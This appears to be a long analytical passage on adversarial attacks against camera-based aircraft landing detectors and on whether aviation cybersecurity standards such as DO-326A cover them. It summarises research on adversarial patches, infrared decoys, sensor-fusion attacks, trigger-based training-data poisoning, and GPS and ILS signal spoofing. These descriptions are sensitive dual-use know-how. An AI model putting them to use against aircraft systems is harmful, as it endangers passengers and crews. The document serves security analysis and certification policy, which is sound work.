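Security researchers don't always separate attacks on the data path from attacks on the physical scene. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)* (2026), which covers small drones, discusses cybersecurity threats and groups tampering with image streams together with patches, projected light and decoys under the heading "Visual Sensor Spoofing". Some specialists evidently consider a printed patch a cybersecurity problem, though this doesn't settle what the aviation standards mean.

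### Patterns seen from above

Overhead images of vehicles are the closest well-studied case to a runway seen from an approaching aircraft. In an early field trial, Du and colleagues trained a YOLOv3 detector to find cars and optimised patterns to lower its scores. They printed the patterns on coated paper and filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. The table compares the average drop in the detector's score when the researchers drew patterns into existing images with the drop when they filmed printed ones.

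| Scene and placement | Random pattern, drawn in | Optimised pattern, drawn in | Optimised pattern, filmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 29% | 71% | 66% to 80% |
| Side street, on the ground around the car | 22% | 81% | 25% and 57% |
| Car park, on the roof | 51% | 88% | 25% to 79% |

On the side street, the roof patterns worked almost as well in the field as on the computer. The ground patterns had looked stronger on the computer but did much worse in the field. A ground pattern's effect depends on its exact position relative to the object, so small placement errors or changes of viewpoint disturb it. The ground patterns are the better comparison for the runway case, because the attacker there also changes the target's surroundings.

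A lower score also doesn't always mean the detector misses the car. The undisturbed scores in the researchers' examples were above 0.9, so a 25% reduction leaves an average well above the 0.5 threshold. The field trial compared optimised patterns with no pattern. Since random patterns had a considerable effect in the edited images, some of the reduction in the field probably came from covering part of the car with paper.

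Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, repeated the computer part of this work with similar results. Their best pattern, again on the ground, reduced scores by 85.5%. The detector's average precision, a standard measure of overall accuracy, fell from 56% without patterns to 7%, compared with 27% with a random pattern. Their field results, however, come from the earlier trial. The table of those results credits Du and colleagues, and the frame counts for both locations match the earlier ones exactly.

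Shrestha and colleagues were more careful to separate the effect of a pattern's design from the effect of an object simply being there. They rendered vehicles in a flight simulator, put decals on them, and compared each optimised decal with a plain one of the same size. Against four detectors, the optimised decals gained at most 2.6 percentage points over the plain ones. The optimised decals did better against several networks that mark vehicle pixels. Against one of these networks, the success rate in views from nearly overhead fell from 69% at 19 to 30 metres to under 4% at 50 to 63 metres. The rate was zero in views more than 60 degrees from the vertical.

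The same researchers then printed a decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed them at distances scaled to match the simulation. The attack on the detector failed in all 21 usable pairs of photographs, whereas the simulation had predicted a 12.1% success rate. Even if the true rate were 12.1%, 21 failures in a row would happen about one time in fifteen, so Shrestha and colleagues claim only that the real rate is probably below 13.3%. They estimate that a proper test would need around a hundred pairs. They also cite Woo and Lee as independent evidence of a gap between simulation and reality, but the source of the field data weakens that evidence.

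The drop in effectiveness from simulation to the field therefore ranges from almost nothing to too large for a small trial to measure, depending on the placement, the detector and the distance. Distance matters most for an aircraft, because each pixel covers more ground as the camera moves away, which blurs the pattern's detail. A pattern on open land could be much larger than a car roof, which would offset some of this, but an airliner begins its approach much farther away than any of these cameras were.

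No field trial of an attack on a runway detector appears to have been published. *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection* (2024) lists robustness to adversarial attacks as one of three significant challenges for the technology, but the evidence for physical attacks comes from cars and people. A physical attack on a runway detector is therefore plausible by analogy.

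Gariel and colleagues go further for a different task, detecting other aircraft in flight, and argue that no adversary could systematically change much of what the camera records. This is reasonable for a camera looking at open sky, although a pattern does not need to fill much of the image, and the other aircraft could carry one. The argument is much weaker near an airport, where the camera looks down at land that people can walk on.

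### Infrared cameras and combined sensors

Designers often propose adding a second kind of sensor, on the theory that a pattern made to fool one will not fool the other. Infrared cameras are a natural choice for landing at night or in haze. They record heat instead of colour, so a printed pattern would seem to have little effect on them.

Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Thermal Topology Collapse*, nevertheless found that patches cooler than the body could hide people from infrared pedestrian detectors. For each of nine detectors, they optimised a smooth pattern to work on many people and tested it in edited images. Success rates on their main set of images ranged from 20% to 90%, and older network designs were fooled more often than newer ones built on transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to each other. A pattern made for YOLOv3 succeeded 62% of the time on that detector,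 60% on Faster R-CNN and only 14% on DETR, a transformer. An attack could therefore often fail if the attacker doesn't know which detector an aircraft carries.

In physical tests against YOLOv3, the success rate was 92.6%, higher than in the edited images. The two sets of images are not comparable, so this doesn't show that the attack works better in physical conditions. The researchers filmed people from 4.8 to 8.4 metres away, and the success rate fell from 100% at 6 metres to 85% at 8.4 metres. The trial provides no direct evidence about infrared detection from hundreds of metres.

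One pattern can also affect both visible and infrared cameras. *CDUPatch* (2025) reports patches that deceived detectors using both kinds of image in real scenes, because areas of different colour also give off different amounts of heat. The effect was reliable only at viewing angles up to about 50 degrees.

Cameras and lidar have less in common, so deceiving both takes more work. Khan and Hasan tested what would happen if an attacker managed it. In each of 400 recorded driving scenes, they inserted a picture of a car or pedestrian into the camera image and a matching cluster of points at the same place in the lidar data. The perception software accepted the phantom object in 342 scenes (85.5%), and it accepted cars slightly more often than pedestrians.

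This experiment used no lasers or physical sensors. The inserted objects came from other real recordings, so the software's output was reasonable given what looked like good data from two sources. The result shows that agreement between sensors does not prove an object exists, but it gives little indication of how hard it would be to create that agreement on a road. An attacker would need to keep two devices aligned with a moving vehicle and synchronised with its sensors, whatever the sunlight. The headline figure also does not separate the camera's contribution from the lidar's.

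An attacker may not need to deceive both sensors. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested five systems that combine a camera with radar, using eight kinds of simulated camera interference and three kinds of simulated radar interference. Moderate interference with the camera was enough to severely degrade object detection and depth estimates. A second sensor protects a system only if the software gives it enough weight to override the first, and these systems apparently relied heavily on the camera.

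### Defences against an attacker who adapts

Researchers have proposed many defences. Ghazanfari and colleagues list training on corrupted images, software that flags unusual inputs, geometric checks between camera and lidar, and methods that limit how much any small region of an image can influence the result. Engineers can also include attack examples among the training images, which is called adversarial training. According to the drone survey, this takes too much computing power for small aircraft.

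A defence tested only on attacks designed before it existed is easy to overrate. An attacker who knows about the defence can include it in the optimisation and search for a pattern that beats both the detector and the defence. Du and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Carlini and Wagner whose title states that two early defences "are not robust to adversarial examples".

The monitor that Katz and colleagues propose shows how this might happen. It makes many slightly altered copies of an incoming image, runs the detector on each, and counts how often the answer stays the same. The answer should be stable for a genuine image, but small random changes to an adversarial image often change the answer back to the correct one, so the monitor flags unstable answers for a person to examine. It worked very well for some categories of image against attacks made by editing pixels.

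A physical pattern may keep fooling the detector when the image changes slightly. The averaging in the formula above selects for patterns that still work when the view, brightness and noise change, and Du and colleagues added random noise during optimisation for that purpose. The detector would then probably give the same wrong answer for nearly every copy, and the monitor would accept the image. This is an inference from how the two methods work, since Katz and colleagues tested the monitor on digital attacks. It suggests that the monitor's success against edited images is weak evidence that it would catch patterns on cloth or in paint.

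In principle, certified defences still work when attackers adapt to them. PatchGuard and PatchCleanser, both named by Ghazanfari and colleagues, guarantee mathematically that no patch up to an assumed size can change the answer for certain images, whatever the attacker knows. The guarantee lapses if the patch is larger than assumed, and a pattern on the ground takes up more of the image as the aircraft descends. Both methods were also designed to label whole images, which is simpler than locating a runway. Formal proofs about networks are limited too, because, as Gariel and colleagues explain, they do not yet scale well to the large networks that modern vision systems use.

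The studies of these aerial detectors do not report how any defence performs against an attacker who has adapted to it. Shrestha and colleagues tested no defences, and warn that methods that search for fine detail might miss their decals, which contain less of it than the patches others usually use to test defences. Woo and Lee point to a recent benchmark in which how well a defence located patches did not reliably predict whether the detector recovered. A manufacturer claiming protection against a determined attacker would have to produce most of the evidence itself. Ghazanfari and colleagues say that the existing regulatory frameworks for such cameras include no criteria for judging that evidence.

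### A false output without a fault

If a cloth on the ground caused a bad landing, investigators would have trouble finding anything broken. The lens and the camera would pass their tests. Of the five things that determine a detector's output, four would be exactly as the regulator had approved them, and the fifth, the image, would accurately show the ground and the cloth.

A detector that an attacker has fooled might still meet its specification. Gariel and colleagues suggest that requirements for a detector should set maximum rates of false and missed detections, measured on a representative set of images. Such requirements allow some mistakes, which may include the one the attacker has found.

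An attack on the data path could in principle be found by comparing the data that left the camera with the data that reached the detector. False lidar points misrepresent the scene from the moment the sensor records them. With the cloth, the data accurately represent the scene until the detector interprets them, and the first error is the runway position it reports.

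## Whether a sensor is an interface and a signal can be unauthorized

A cloth beside the runway can fool the detector without changing anything the regulator approved, so a manufacturer could reasonably ask what the attacker has interacted with. No standards committee, regulator or researcher appears to have published an answer for learned detectors. Anyone arguing either way has to rely on the wording of the definition and on what officials have written about other attacks.

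The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told EASA that the drafting of ED-203A had involved "a lot of discussions on the scope, perimeter and exclusions" of IUEI. It asked for a clear definition in the European proposal. EASA declined, replying that the text reflected a consensus among the working groups.

Reconstructed, the argument for including the cloth runs as follows:

1. The attacker acts deliberately.
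2. The camera's lens is a point where information enters an aircraft system, so it is an interface.
3. Showing the camera a scene made to fool the detector is an unauthorized use of that interface, or a disruption of the information that passes through it.
4. The definition expressly includes forged data and the effects of external systems, so an attacker can create the false information outside the aircraft.
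5. The attack is therefore IUEI, unless the exclusion clause removes it.

### The working group's explanation of the words

The closest thing to an official commentary is *Aircraft System Information Security / Protection* (Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, 2016), the report of the working group that proposed the American rule. It explains the term word by word. The group included manufacturers, operators, standards groups and regulators, who agreed on the details by full consensus. EASA referred the UK Civil Aviation Authority to this explanation.

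- **Intentional** means that the event begins with a deliberate human act. The author of a piece of malware supplies the intention, not the mechanic who unknowingly plugs in an infected USB drive.
- **Unauthorized** means that the system's definition or function does not permit the event. Malware is unauthorized because it does things that the designer did not plan.
- **Electronic** separates the interaction from a physical attack, and is easier to think of as "digital in nature". Malware that makes a function fail is electronic, but a hammer is not.

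These explanations are non-binding advice to the FAA. The group also recommended that RTCA's committee develop guidance on the definition for its revised methods document, but RTCA's freely available scope statement for that revision does not include the explanations.

The runway case meets the first premise under the group's account of intention because the person who computed the pattern has the required intent, even if a hired labourer who doesn't know its purpose spreads it on the grass. A harder case would be a landowner who wants only privacy and paints a barn roof with a pattern that stops drones from recognizing the building. The act is deliberate and might affect a drone that relies on such landmarks. The definition doesn't require a wish to harm the aircraft, so the landowner seems to meet the premise too, though the drafters may not have wanted to include such cases.

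### Whether a lens is an interface

RTCA's scope statements refer to aircraft system interfaces without defining them. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Protection of Aircraft Systems from Intentional Unauthorized Electronic Interactions* is more helpful because an applicant using it for a small aeroplane has to work out whether any security work is necessary. It contains two tests for this, which give different results for a camera.

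One test is whether the design has external connectivity, meaning a connection to an outside network or device. If it has none, the applicant needs only a short statement that the security requirements don't apply. The practice defines connectivity as a capacity to interconnect "platforms, systems, and applications", and its examples include Wi-Fi, Bluetooth, USB ports and loadable databases. A field fits neither the definition nor the examples, so a manufacturer whose camera has no outside connection could write only the short statement.

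The other test is which way information flows. If information flows inward across the aeroplane's security perimeter, the applicant must address IUEI. In the sample statement for a system that needs no security work, all information flows outward. A landing camera brings information in, so by this test the applicant must address IUEI for it.

The practice does not explain what to do when the tests give different results, probably because it was written with data links in mind, where connectivity and inward flow usually go together. Later steps support that reading, since they require the applicant to record, for each logical data path, the application that produces the data, the application that consumes it, and the protocol between them. When a sensor detects a hillside, there is no producing application or protocol to record.

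The main objection to the second premise is that an interface is a designed exchange in which both sides follow an agreed format, and a landscape follows no such format. DASA, Australia's military aviation regulator, describes the threat similarly. The *Cyber Security* chapter of its design requirements identifies the vulnerable points as the interconnections between aircraft systems and parts.

An interface can't require two-way exchange, though. An Airbus diagram in Martini's training slides lists satellite navigation and the instrument landing system among the links between aircraft and ground, and an aircraft only receives those signals. This answers only half of the objection, because the receivers are designed for a known kind of transmitter using a published format, whereas the camera takes in light from any source.

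A supporter of inclusion could also argue from the purpose of a security boundary. ASTM defines a system boundary as the place where "a change in trust occurs". That fits a lens fairly well, since the manufacturer controls everything behind it and nothing in front of it. Ghazanfari and colleagues similarly count the sensors of electric air taxis among the subsystems with their own "attack surfaces", the places where an attacker can get at a system. An information paper presented to ICAO in 2018 describes cybersecurity as protecting information and the systems and interfaces "processing, exchanging, or storing" it. A camera with a detector behind it processes information, whether or not it exchanges any.

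A broad reading of "interface" is hard to limit. If a lens is an interface because information enters there, so is a pitot tube, the small forward-facing pipe that measures airspeed from air pressure. Putting tape over one would then deny the use of an aircraft interface, yet nobody calls that a cyberattack. A supporter of the broad reading could reply that the exclusion of physical attacks rules out the tape, or that only sensors whose output software must interpret should count. The first reply relies heavily on the exclusion, and the second makes a sensible distinction that appears nowhere in the text.

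The standard could cover these signals even if a sensor is not an interface. The definition refers to information "and/or" interfaces, so an attack on the information alone is enough. An engineer listing an aircraft's interfaces for a security assessment would probably leave out a camera's lens, but the attack could still be covered if it affected the information that comes through the lens.

### Who could authorize a view of the ground

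If authorization means a person's consent, the word has no application to a scene, and the third premise fails.

The working group's explanation avoids this difficulty because it bases permission on the design. The designer of a runway detector intends it to receive light from everything ahead of the aircraft, including fields, lakes and car parks, and to report the real runway. The designer does not intend anyone to steer the aircraft with a pattern. On this account, the cloth is unauthorized in the same sense as malware, even though no one has explicitly forbidden it.

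Martini's training slides support the same reading. In them, Martini explains that "unauthorised" does not mean unlawful. An attacker who lays the cloth on his own land may be breaking no law about land, but that would not make the interaction authorized.

Using a function as designed still counts as IUEI if the purpose is to make the system do something dangerous. The working group's examples of IUEI begin with "Misuse of designed system functionality" to change how a system operates and cause harm or danger. The group seems to have anticipated the kind of argument a manufacturer could make here, that the cloth uses the camera as planned because the designer wanted the detector to score every patch of ground and expected some scores to be wrong.

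The attacker does not have to break in either, because access is only one of the seven acts in the definition, which lists "use" and "disruption" separately. Flooding a public website with requests, for example, disrupts it without gaining access. The cloth also gains no access in the sense used in Martini's slides, which describe a cyberattack in four stages. The third stage, called breach, consists of exploiting a weakness to gain some form of unauthorized access.

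The working group treats authorization, like intention, as depending on the attacker's state of mind. If so, "unauthorized" adds little to the requirement of intention when someone arranges a scene to fool a detector, since almost any deliberate deception would be unauthorized.

### A parallel in computer crime law

Whether a signal sent to a sensor can be unauthorized is also a question under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main US federal law against hacking, though the act has no bearing on aircraft certification. American lawyers have argued for decades about what "access" and "authorization" mean in it. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (Calo, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) applies the act to several invented cases. In one, the founder of a driverless car company defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant so that the competitor's cars read them as speed limit signs, and someone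 is hurt.

The statute prohibits knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damaging a computer without authorization. A prosecutor could argue that the altered sign transmits information to the car. The defence could argue that the founder did not bypass any security measure, and that making small changes to the visible world is nothing like sending code. Calo and colleagues thought the two arguments might be equally strong.

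Another of their cases concerns only authorization. A man hides a command in the sound of a television advertisement, and his former partner's voice assistant obeys it and publishes her location. He causes harm, but he does so through voice control, which they call an "authorized mechanism" of the device. The manufacturer makes the same argument about the camera.

Courts have read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act both broadly and narrowly. In *United States v. Mitra*, the court treated a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch system as a transmission under the Act. In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler found that pressing a poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner, and the court declined to apply the Act because he had circumvented nothing. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) described a split in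 how the Act was interpreted. The following year, the Supreme Court took the narrow view in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that people do not exceed their authorized access merely by using it for an improper purpose.

That narrowness makes sense in a criminal statute. Calo and colleagues worried that a court that convicted the founder would struggle to acquit someone who wears make-up to confuse face recognition cameras. The aviation definition determines what a manufacturer must examine before selling an aircraft, so a broad reading adds engineering work, not criminal liability. Calo and colleagues noticed the same difference in their own field, and suggested that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, could penalize companies whose products are too easy to trick "without committing to the idea that tricking is hacking".

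### A true picture and a false report

Even if placing the cloth is an unauthorized use of something, the definition still requires an act upon information or an interface. A manufacturer can point out that the camera's data are a true record of the ground, neither modified by the attacker nor forged.

Martini's slides describe the integrity of information as its accuracy and reliability. By that standard, the runway position has lost its integrity because it is false, even though the picture is accurate. The guidance system uses only the position.

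Whether the attacker "modified" the position is less clear, because modifying something normally means changing an existing version, and here the detector never produced a correct one. The other verbs fit better, depending on the attack. If the pattern stops the detector from finding the runway, the guidance system loses information it should have had, which is close to "denial" or "disruption". If the pattern creates a runway where there is none, the natural comparison is with forged data, though it is imperfect. A cloth painted with runway markings is more a forged runway than forged data, and a computed pattern that looks like coloured noise to a person doesn't imitate anything.

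One of Martini's examples weakens the objection that the record is true. An attacker prepares a badly formed flight plan and loads it onto a cockpit display, whose software crashes when the pilot activates the plan. The display has an exact copy of the attacker's file, so its record is also true in a sense. It is still an attack because someone shaped the input to trigger a flaw in the software that reads it. The cloth works the same way, except that the flight plan was already data when it reached the aircraft.

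The working group stated that trying to use a system's vulnerability to alter its availability, integrity or confidentiality is IUEI. Taken at face value, this principle covers both examples. ASTM's definition of a vulnerability is broad enough to include a weakness in a system's design that could lead to a security event, and a detector that reliably mistakes a certain pattern for a runway has such a weakness. Under EASA's guidance, a system should have either no identifiable vulnerabilities after any mitigation, or none that an attacker could exploit to create an unacceptable hazard.

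The objection that the picture is accurate is one of the easier ones to answer. An accurate picture shows that the attacker left the camera's data alone, but the definition does not single out the camera's data.

### Electronic means digital

The word "electronic" is a greater obstacle to reading the standard as covering these signals. The working group wrote that "electronic means digital, not electrical". This bears directly on sensors, because the group concluded that "analog attacks on digital hardware are not electronic interaction", whereas digital attacks that come through analog connections are.

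An analog signal varies continuously, as light, heat and sound do, while a digital signal consists of separate symbols, such as ones and zeros. The light or heat from a cloth, a lamp or a heater reaches the aircraft as an analog signal, which the camera then turns into numbers. On a plain reading, the group placed such signals outside the definition.

The text published in 2018 no longer says "electronic information", but this is weaker evidence than it seems that the definition extends beyond digital threats. The working group's 2016 report quotes a definition that already omits "electronic" and credits it to the glossary of DO-356, whose only published edition at the time was that of 2014. The wording is therefore older than the 2018 revision, and the working group still took the threat to be digital. In June 2020, EASA answered a comment from Bombardier by giving the 2014 wording, including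 "electronic information", as the definition of IUEI.

A better reply starts from the other half of the group's sentence. An old telephone modem sent digital messages as sound, and malware that arrived that way would plainly be a digital attack through an analog connection. Light can also carry digital messages. Suppose a drone reads square barcodes on the ground to find its landing pad, and an attacker prints one containing a harmful command. The barcode is ink on paper and reaches the drone as ordinary light, but it carries symbols that software decodes, so it should fall under the definition. Paint and cloth therefore can't be excluded merely because they are physical materials.

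The computed pattern lies between the barcode and a decoy runway. It exploits the detector's arithmetic, so it targets software, whereas the group's exclusion mentions attacks on digital *hardware*, which better describes a laser that burns out the camera. But unlike the barcode, the pattern contains no message. The camera measures its brightness and colour, as it would with grass.

A decoy runway made of white boards is even harder to fit within DO-326A's scope, because it might fool a tired pilot as well as a detector, and people were building decoys long before there were computers.

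The group's aims leave some room for the broader reading. It wanted a rule that was "agnostic to the type of equipment, system, technology, or solution", because information technology changes quickly. But the same report describes the term's ultimate purpose as covering malicious attacks through digital means, and that statement is more specific. An official relying only on the group's explanation would probably decide that the term excludes the decoy, but could decide either way on the computed pattern.

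### Three attacks and a poisoned training set

Attacks that produce the same error can differ in which of the premises they satisfy. In the table, "unauthorized" means what it does for the working group, that the design does not permit the event.

| Attack | What the attacker acts on | Unauthorized? | Digital? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering camera frames on the aircraft's network | Data inside the aircraft | Yes | Yes |
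| Projecting an image onto the ground | Light that reaches the lens | Probably | Arguable |
| Placing a heat source that imitates a vehicle | Heat that reaches the sensor | Probably | No |
| Poisoning the detector's training images | Files used to build the detector | Yes after a break-in, otherwise doubtful | Yes |

The network attack satisfies every premise. An intruder changes the frames between the camera and the detector so that they show a runway in the wrong place. This modifies electronic information on an aircraft system, which even the narrow 2014 wording covers, so it doesn't matter whether a lens counts as an interface. The intruder could insert the same picture that the cloth would have produced. The detector would make the same mistake and the aircraft would fly the same path, but the network attack would clearly be IUEI, while the cloth attack might not be.

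An attacker with a projector turns a digital file into light, which the camera turns back into numbers. Unlike a cloth, the projector is clearly an external system. Someone who thinks DO-326A covers such signals could therefore describe this as a digital attack through an analog connection, with the field as the connection. The weakness in this argument is that paint could have given the camera the same input.

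Suppose an air taxi uses an infrared camera to check that its landing pad is clear, and somebody leaves a gas heater inside a metal box about the size of a small car. The detector reports a vehicle, and the aircraft turns away with little charge left in its battery. The attacker is acting on purpose, and the designer did not plan for anyone to control the aircraft with a heater, but little else supports counting this as IUEI. The attack involves no computer, file or code outside the aircraft. The camera correctly records a warm object, and the detector correctly registers that something is there. A person looking at the same infrared picture might make the same mistake, so it's doubtful that the attacker has exploited a software flaw at all. A definition of IUEI that covered this case would also cover almost any decoy.

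Poisoned training data differ from a deceptive physical signal because they corrupt the detector through a data path, long before the flight. For example, an attacker could get into the developer's files and label pictures of a certain striped patch as runways, and the detector would learn the false label during training. Calo and colleagues describe a subtle version in which a model mislabels only the pictures that contain a chosen trigger, such as rabbits with a particular patch of hair, so ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the attack.

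The attack happens on an office computer, perhaps years before the aircraft flies, but the working group wrote that where an attack originates is unimportant. If the manufacturer then sends the retrained detector to the aircraft as a software update, ASTM's practice requires the applicant to assess the means of loading it as a form of connectivity.

It is again uncertain whether an attack is unauthorized if nobody breaks in. Many developers collect training pictures from the internet, where an attacker could publish misleading ones. Calo and colleagues imagine teenagers who teach a credit-scoring system that skateboarders are cautious by submitting thousands of ratings through a page that invites the public to rate. They found the case ambiguous, since the teenagers were arguably playing by the rules. Under the working group's explanation, the answer for an aircraft would still depend on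 what the designer planned, and sabotaged pictures would be unauthorized because no designer plans to train on them.

To use the poisoned detector, the attacker still has to lay a striped cloth at the end of the runway, just as in the original runway case, because the trigger does nothing until the detector sees it. Laying out the cloth is part of a recognized electronic attack if the attacker planted the weakness in the training files, but its status is uncertain if the attacker found a weakness left by ordinary training.

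## Jamming, disturbance and false radio signals

The definition's exclusion clause removes physical attacks and, depending on the version, electromagnetic jamming or electromagnetic disturbance, even if they meet every other part of the definition. A pattern on the ground is a physical object that reaches the aircraft as light, so a manufacturer could argue that either exclusion covers it. False radio signals pose a similar problem, and regulators have been dealing with them for much longer than with learned detectors.

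### Who handles the excluded attacks

Physical attacks fall mainly under aviation security. Annex 17 of the international civil aviation convention requires countries to protect aviation against "acts of unlawful interference" such as hijacking and sabotage, which they do with fences, screening and background checks. The working group that proposed the American security rule left out attacks by people who physically reach an aircraft and damage it, noting that the FAA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Transportation Security Administration already dealt with these.

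Annex 17's list of unlawful acts includes communicating false information that endangers an aircraft. The phrase was probably meant for bomb hoaxes, but it also describes a false radio signal fairly well and might even cover a false runway. The annex also has a standard on protecting critical information systems. These duties fall on governments, airports and airlines, though, so they don't require a manufacturer to build a detector that resists deception.

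Two other sets of rules deal with electromagnetic energy. Radio law restricts what people may transmit. In the United States, for example, the Communications Act prohibits deliberate interference with licensed radio signals. Airworthiness rules on high-intensity radiated fields (HIRF) apply to the aircraft. Section 25.1317 of the FAA's standards for airliners requires a system whose failure would prevent safe flight and landing to keep working in strong radio fields, which peak at 3,000 volts per metre for some frequencies. These fields represent powerful radars and broadcasting stations, not weapons. Meeting the requirement does not show that a receiver would reject a weak false signal in the right format.

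The working group considered treating security as a "particular risk", as regulators treat high-intensity radiated fields (HIRF) and lightning, but members disagreed strongly. One difficulty was that the general safety rule for aircraft systems excludes intentional failures, and members thought adding terrorism to it would set an undesirable precedent. The group recommended a separate security rule, but concluded that manufacturers could approach security in much the same way as a particular risk. As a result, the security rule covers deliberate acts other than the use of strong fields, which the HIRF rule covers whatever their cause.

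### The reasons on record

Neither the working group nor EASA explained in detail why the definition excludes jamming. The working group quoted a version of the definition that gives jamming as an example of a physical attack, as the FAA's footnote later did. The group also excluded electromagnetic pulses from IUEI without giving a reason.

During the consultation on the European rules, the European Cockpit Association asked for a clearer definition and gave jamming as its example. It argued that jamming "could still be a major threat" to individual products or parts, and wanted any exclusions stated and evaluated. EASA refused the request but did not dispute that jamming could be dangerous.

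In the same consultation, the FAA asked that applicants assess their systems against IUEI instead of the draft's broader "information security threats". It argued that cybersecurity is "specific to information data network, and not physical security", and EASA accepted the change. A manufacturer could cite this exchange to exclude a pattern painted on a field, since a field is not part of a data network. But the FAA presented its comment as a matter of consistent wording, and neither agency discussed sensors.

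The most likely reason for the clause is that other people already handle the attacks it excludes. If so, it should not exclude an attack that nobody else handles, and the painted pattern may be one. But a committee can also leave out a subject because it lacks the expertise or authority to deal with it, even if nobody else handles it.

There is also a practical reason to treat jamming differently from deception. A jammed receiver usually indicates that it has lost the signal, and an ordinary safety assessment already considers what happens when a receiver stops working. For satellite navigation, the working group listed existing backups, including ground-based radio beacons and help from air traffic controllers. An attacker could still choose the worst moment or jam many aircraft at once.

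Natural events can produce the same loss. Bryn Jones, who commented on EASA's proposal as an individual, warned that the effects of solar radio bursts and other space weather might look the same as those of a cyberattack. Solar noise can look like jamming, but the sun doesn't produce a consistent set of signals that gives an aircraft a false position. A safety assessment based on natural failures is therefore much more likely to cover jamming than spoofing.

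### Two readings and six attacks

On a narrow reading, the clause excludes only attacks that damage equipment or blind it with energy, so it does not exclude a signal that deceives by its content. On a wide reading, it excludes anything delivered through the aircraft's physical surroundings. The table applies both readings to six attacks, starting with the most clearly physical. An attack that the clause does not exclude must still meet the rest of the definition.

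| Attack | Immediate effect | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting a cable | Breaks a connection | Excluded | Excluded |
| High-power radio pulse | Damages or upsets circuits | Excluded | Excluded |
| Jamming satellite navigation | Drowns the real signal in noise | Excluded | Excluded |
| Dazzling a camera with a laser | Washes out the image | Excluded | Excluded |
| False satellite signal | Gives the receiver a false position | Not excluded | Excluded |
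| Painted pattern near a runway | Makes the detector err | Not excluded | Excluded |

The readings agree on the first four attacks, although the laser is less straightforward than the table suggests. A powerful beam swamps the camera, much like jamming. A weaker beam might leave most of the picture intact and add a row of bright spots that the detector classifies as runway lights. On the narrow reading, turning down the power could bring the attack back within the definition. A manufacturer using that reading would have to consider what each kind of beam does to the detector and could not dismiss lasers as a class.

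The working group's examples of IUEI favour the narrow reading. They include mimicking a real system to deceive an authorized user, which the group called spoofing, and using a communication device to insert or destroy data. They also include sending so much traffic that a system can't function, which blocks the system as jamming does, but with messages instead of noise. The group was evidently willing to cover attacks that only stop something from working, as long as the attacker used data.

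The word "disturbance", which replaced "jamming" in 2018, is the best textual support for the wide reading. It is an established engineering term, and under the European Union's Electromagnetic Compatibility Directive (2014) a disturbance may be "electromagnetic noise, an unwanted signal or a change in the propagation medium". A false satellite signal is an unwanted signal. If the security committees used the word in this sense, they excluded spoofing along with jamming.

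But a malicious message sent over Wi-Fi is also an unwanted signal. Attacks over wireless links are among the main reasons for airworthiness security rules, so the committees cannot have meant to exclude them all. The wide reading has the same problem, since every radio message reaches an aircraft through its physical surroundings. That reading is workable only with an exception for signals that carry data.

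With that exception, a false satellite signal is probably back in scope, because satellite navigation signals carry data. A painted pattern carries no data, so it stays out of scope. This intermediate reading fits the working group's view that "electronic" means digital, and is the one a manufacturer with a camera-based landing system would most want. It would also make the exclusion depend on whether an attack contains data, which the clause does not mention.

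The narrow reading has its own difficulty with patterns that hide a runway. The camera still works, but the guidance system loses the runway position as completely as if someone had jammed the camera. A manufacturer could argue that such a pattern belongs with jamming because both cause a loss that the system can report. That argument would not apply to a pattern that makes the detector report a runway in the wrong place.

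### Three receivers that accept false signals

Satellite navigation, instrument landing and collision avoidance all rely on radio signals that an attacker can imitate. Some of these systems work more like a camera than others.

A satellite navigation receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. For each satellite $i$, it measures an apparent distance

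$$\rho_i=\lVert x-s_i\rVert+cb$$

where $x$ is the receiver's position, $s_i$ is the satellite's position, $c$ is the speed of light and $b$ is the error in the receiver's clock. The satellite's position comes from data in the signal. Four measurements are enough to solve for the three coordinates of $x$ and the clock error. The signals are extremely weak when they arrive, at around $10^{-16}$ watts, so a small transmitter nearby can easily overpower them.

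One way to deceive the receiver is to generate imitation signals with false data or false timing. Another is to record genuine signals at some other place, $x_a$, and rebroadcast them. All the signals then arrive late by the same amount, $\tau$, and the measurement becomes

$$\rho_i=\lVert x_a-s_i\rVert+c(b+\tau)$$

Although all the data it receives is genuine, the receiver treats the shared delay as an error in its own clock and reports the place where the attacker made the recording.

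Airline crews now regularly encounter satellite spoofing. OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in flight operations, found in *GPS Spoofing* (2024) that affected flights rose from about 300 a day in January 2024 to about 1,500 a day in August. The false positions also triggered false terrain warnings. Much of the spoofing was near conflict zones, where the likely targets were drones and missiles rather than airliners. The transmissions were still deliberate, and the definition of IUEI does not require intent to harm the aircraft that receive them.

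An instrument landing system guides aircraft with radio tones rather than position data. Antennas beside the runway transmit two overlapping beams, one carrying a 90-hertz tone and the other a 150-hertz tone. When the aircraft is lined up, the receiver picks up both tones equally. If one is stronger, a cockpit needle moves off centre and the pilot or autopilot steers left or right to correct. A second pair of beams gives height guidance in the same way. An attacker can transmit a stronger signal with a different balance of tones, so that the needle is centred when the aircraft is off course.

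In *Wireless Attacks on Aircraft Instrument Landing Systems*, Sathaye, Schepers and colleagues (2019) sent false landing signals with commercially available radios and controlled the needle on aviation-grade receivers in real time. They also tested the complete attack on a flight simulator's automatic landing function. Their software adjusted the false signal as the aircraft moved, and the simulated aircraft touched down between 18 and more than 50 metres from where it should have. The simulation did not include a crew who might have looked outside, though in thick fog they may see little.

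Collision-avoidance equipment asks nearby aircraft to reply and uses the delay to work out how far away they are. A transponder, the radio that answers, waits a fixed 128 microseconds before replying. If the whole exchange takes time $T$, the distance is

$$R=\frac{c\,(T-128\ \mu\text{s})}{2}$$

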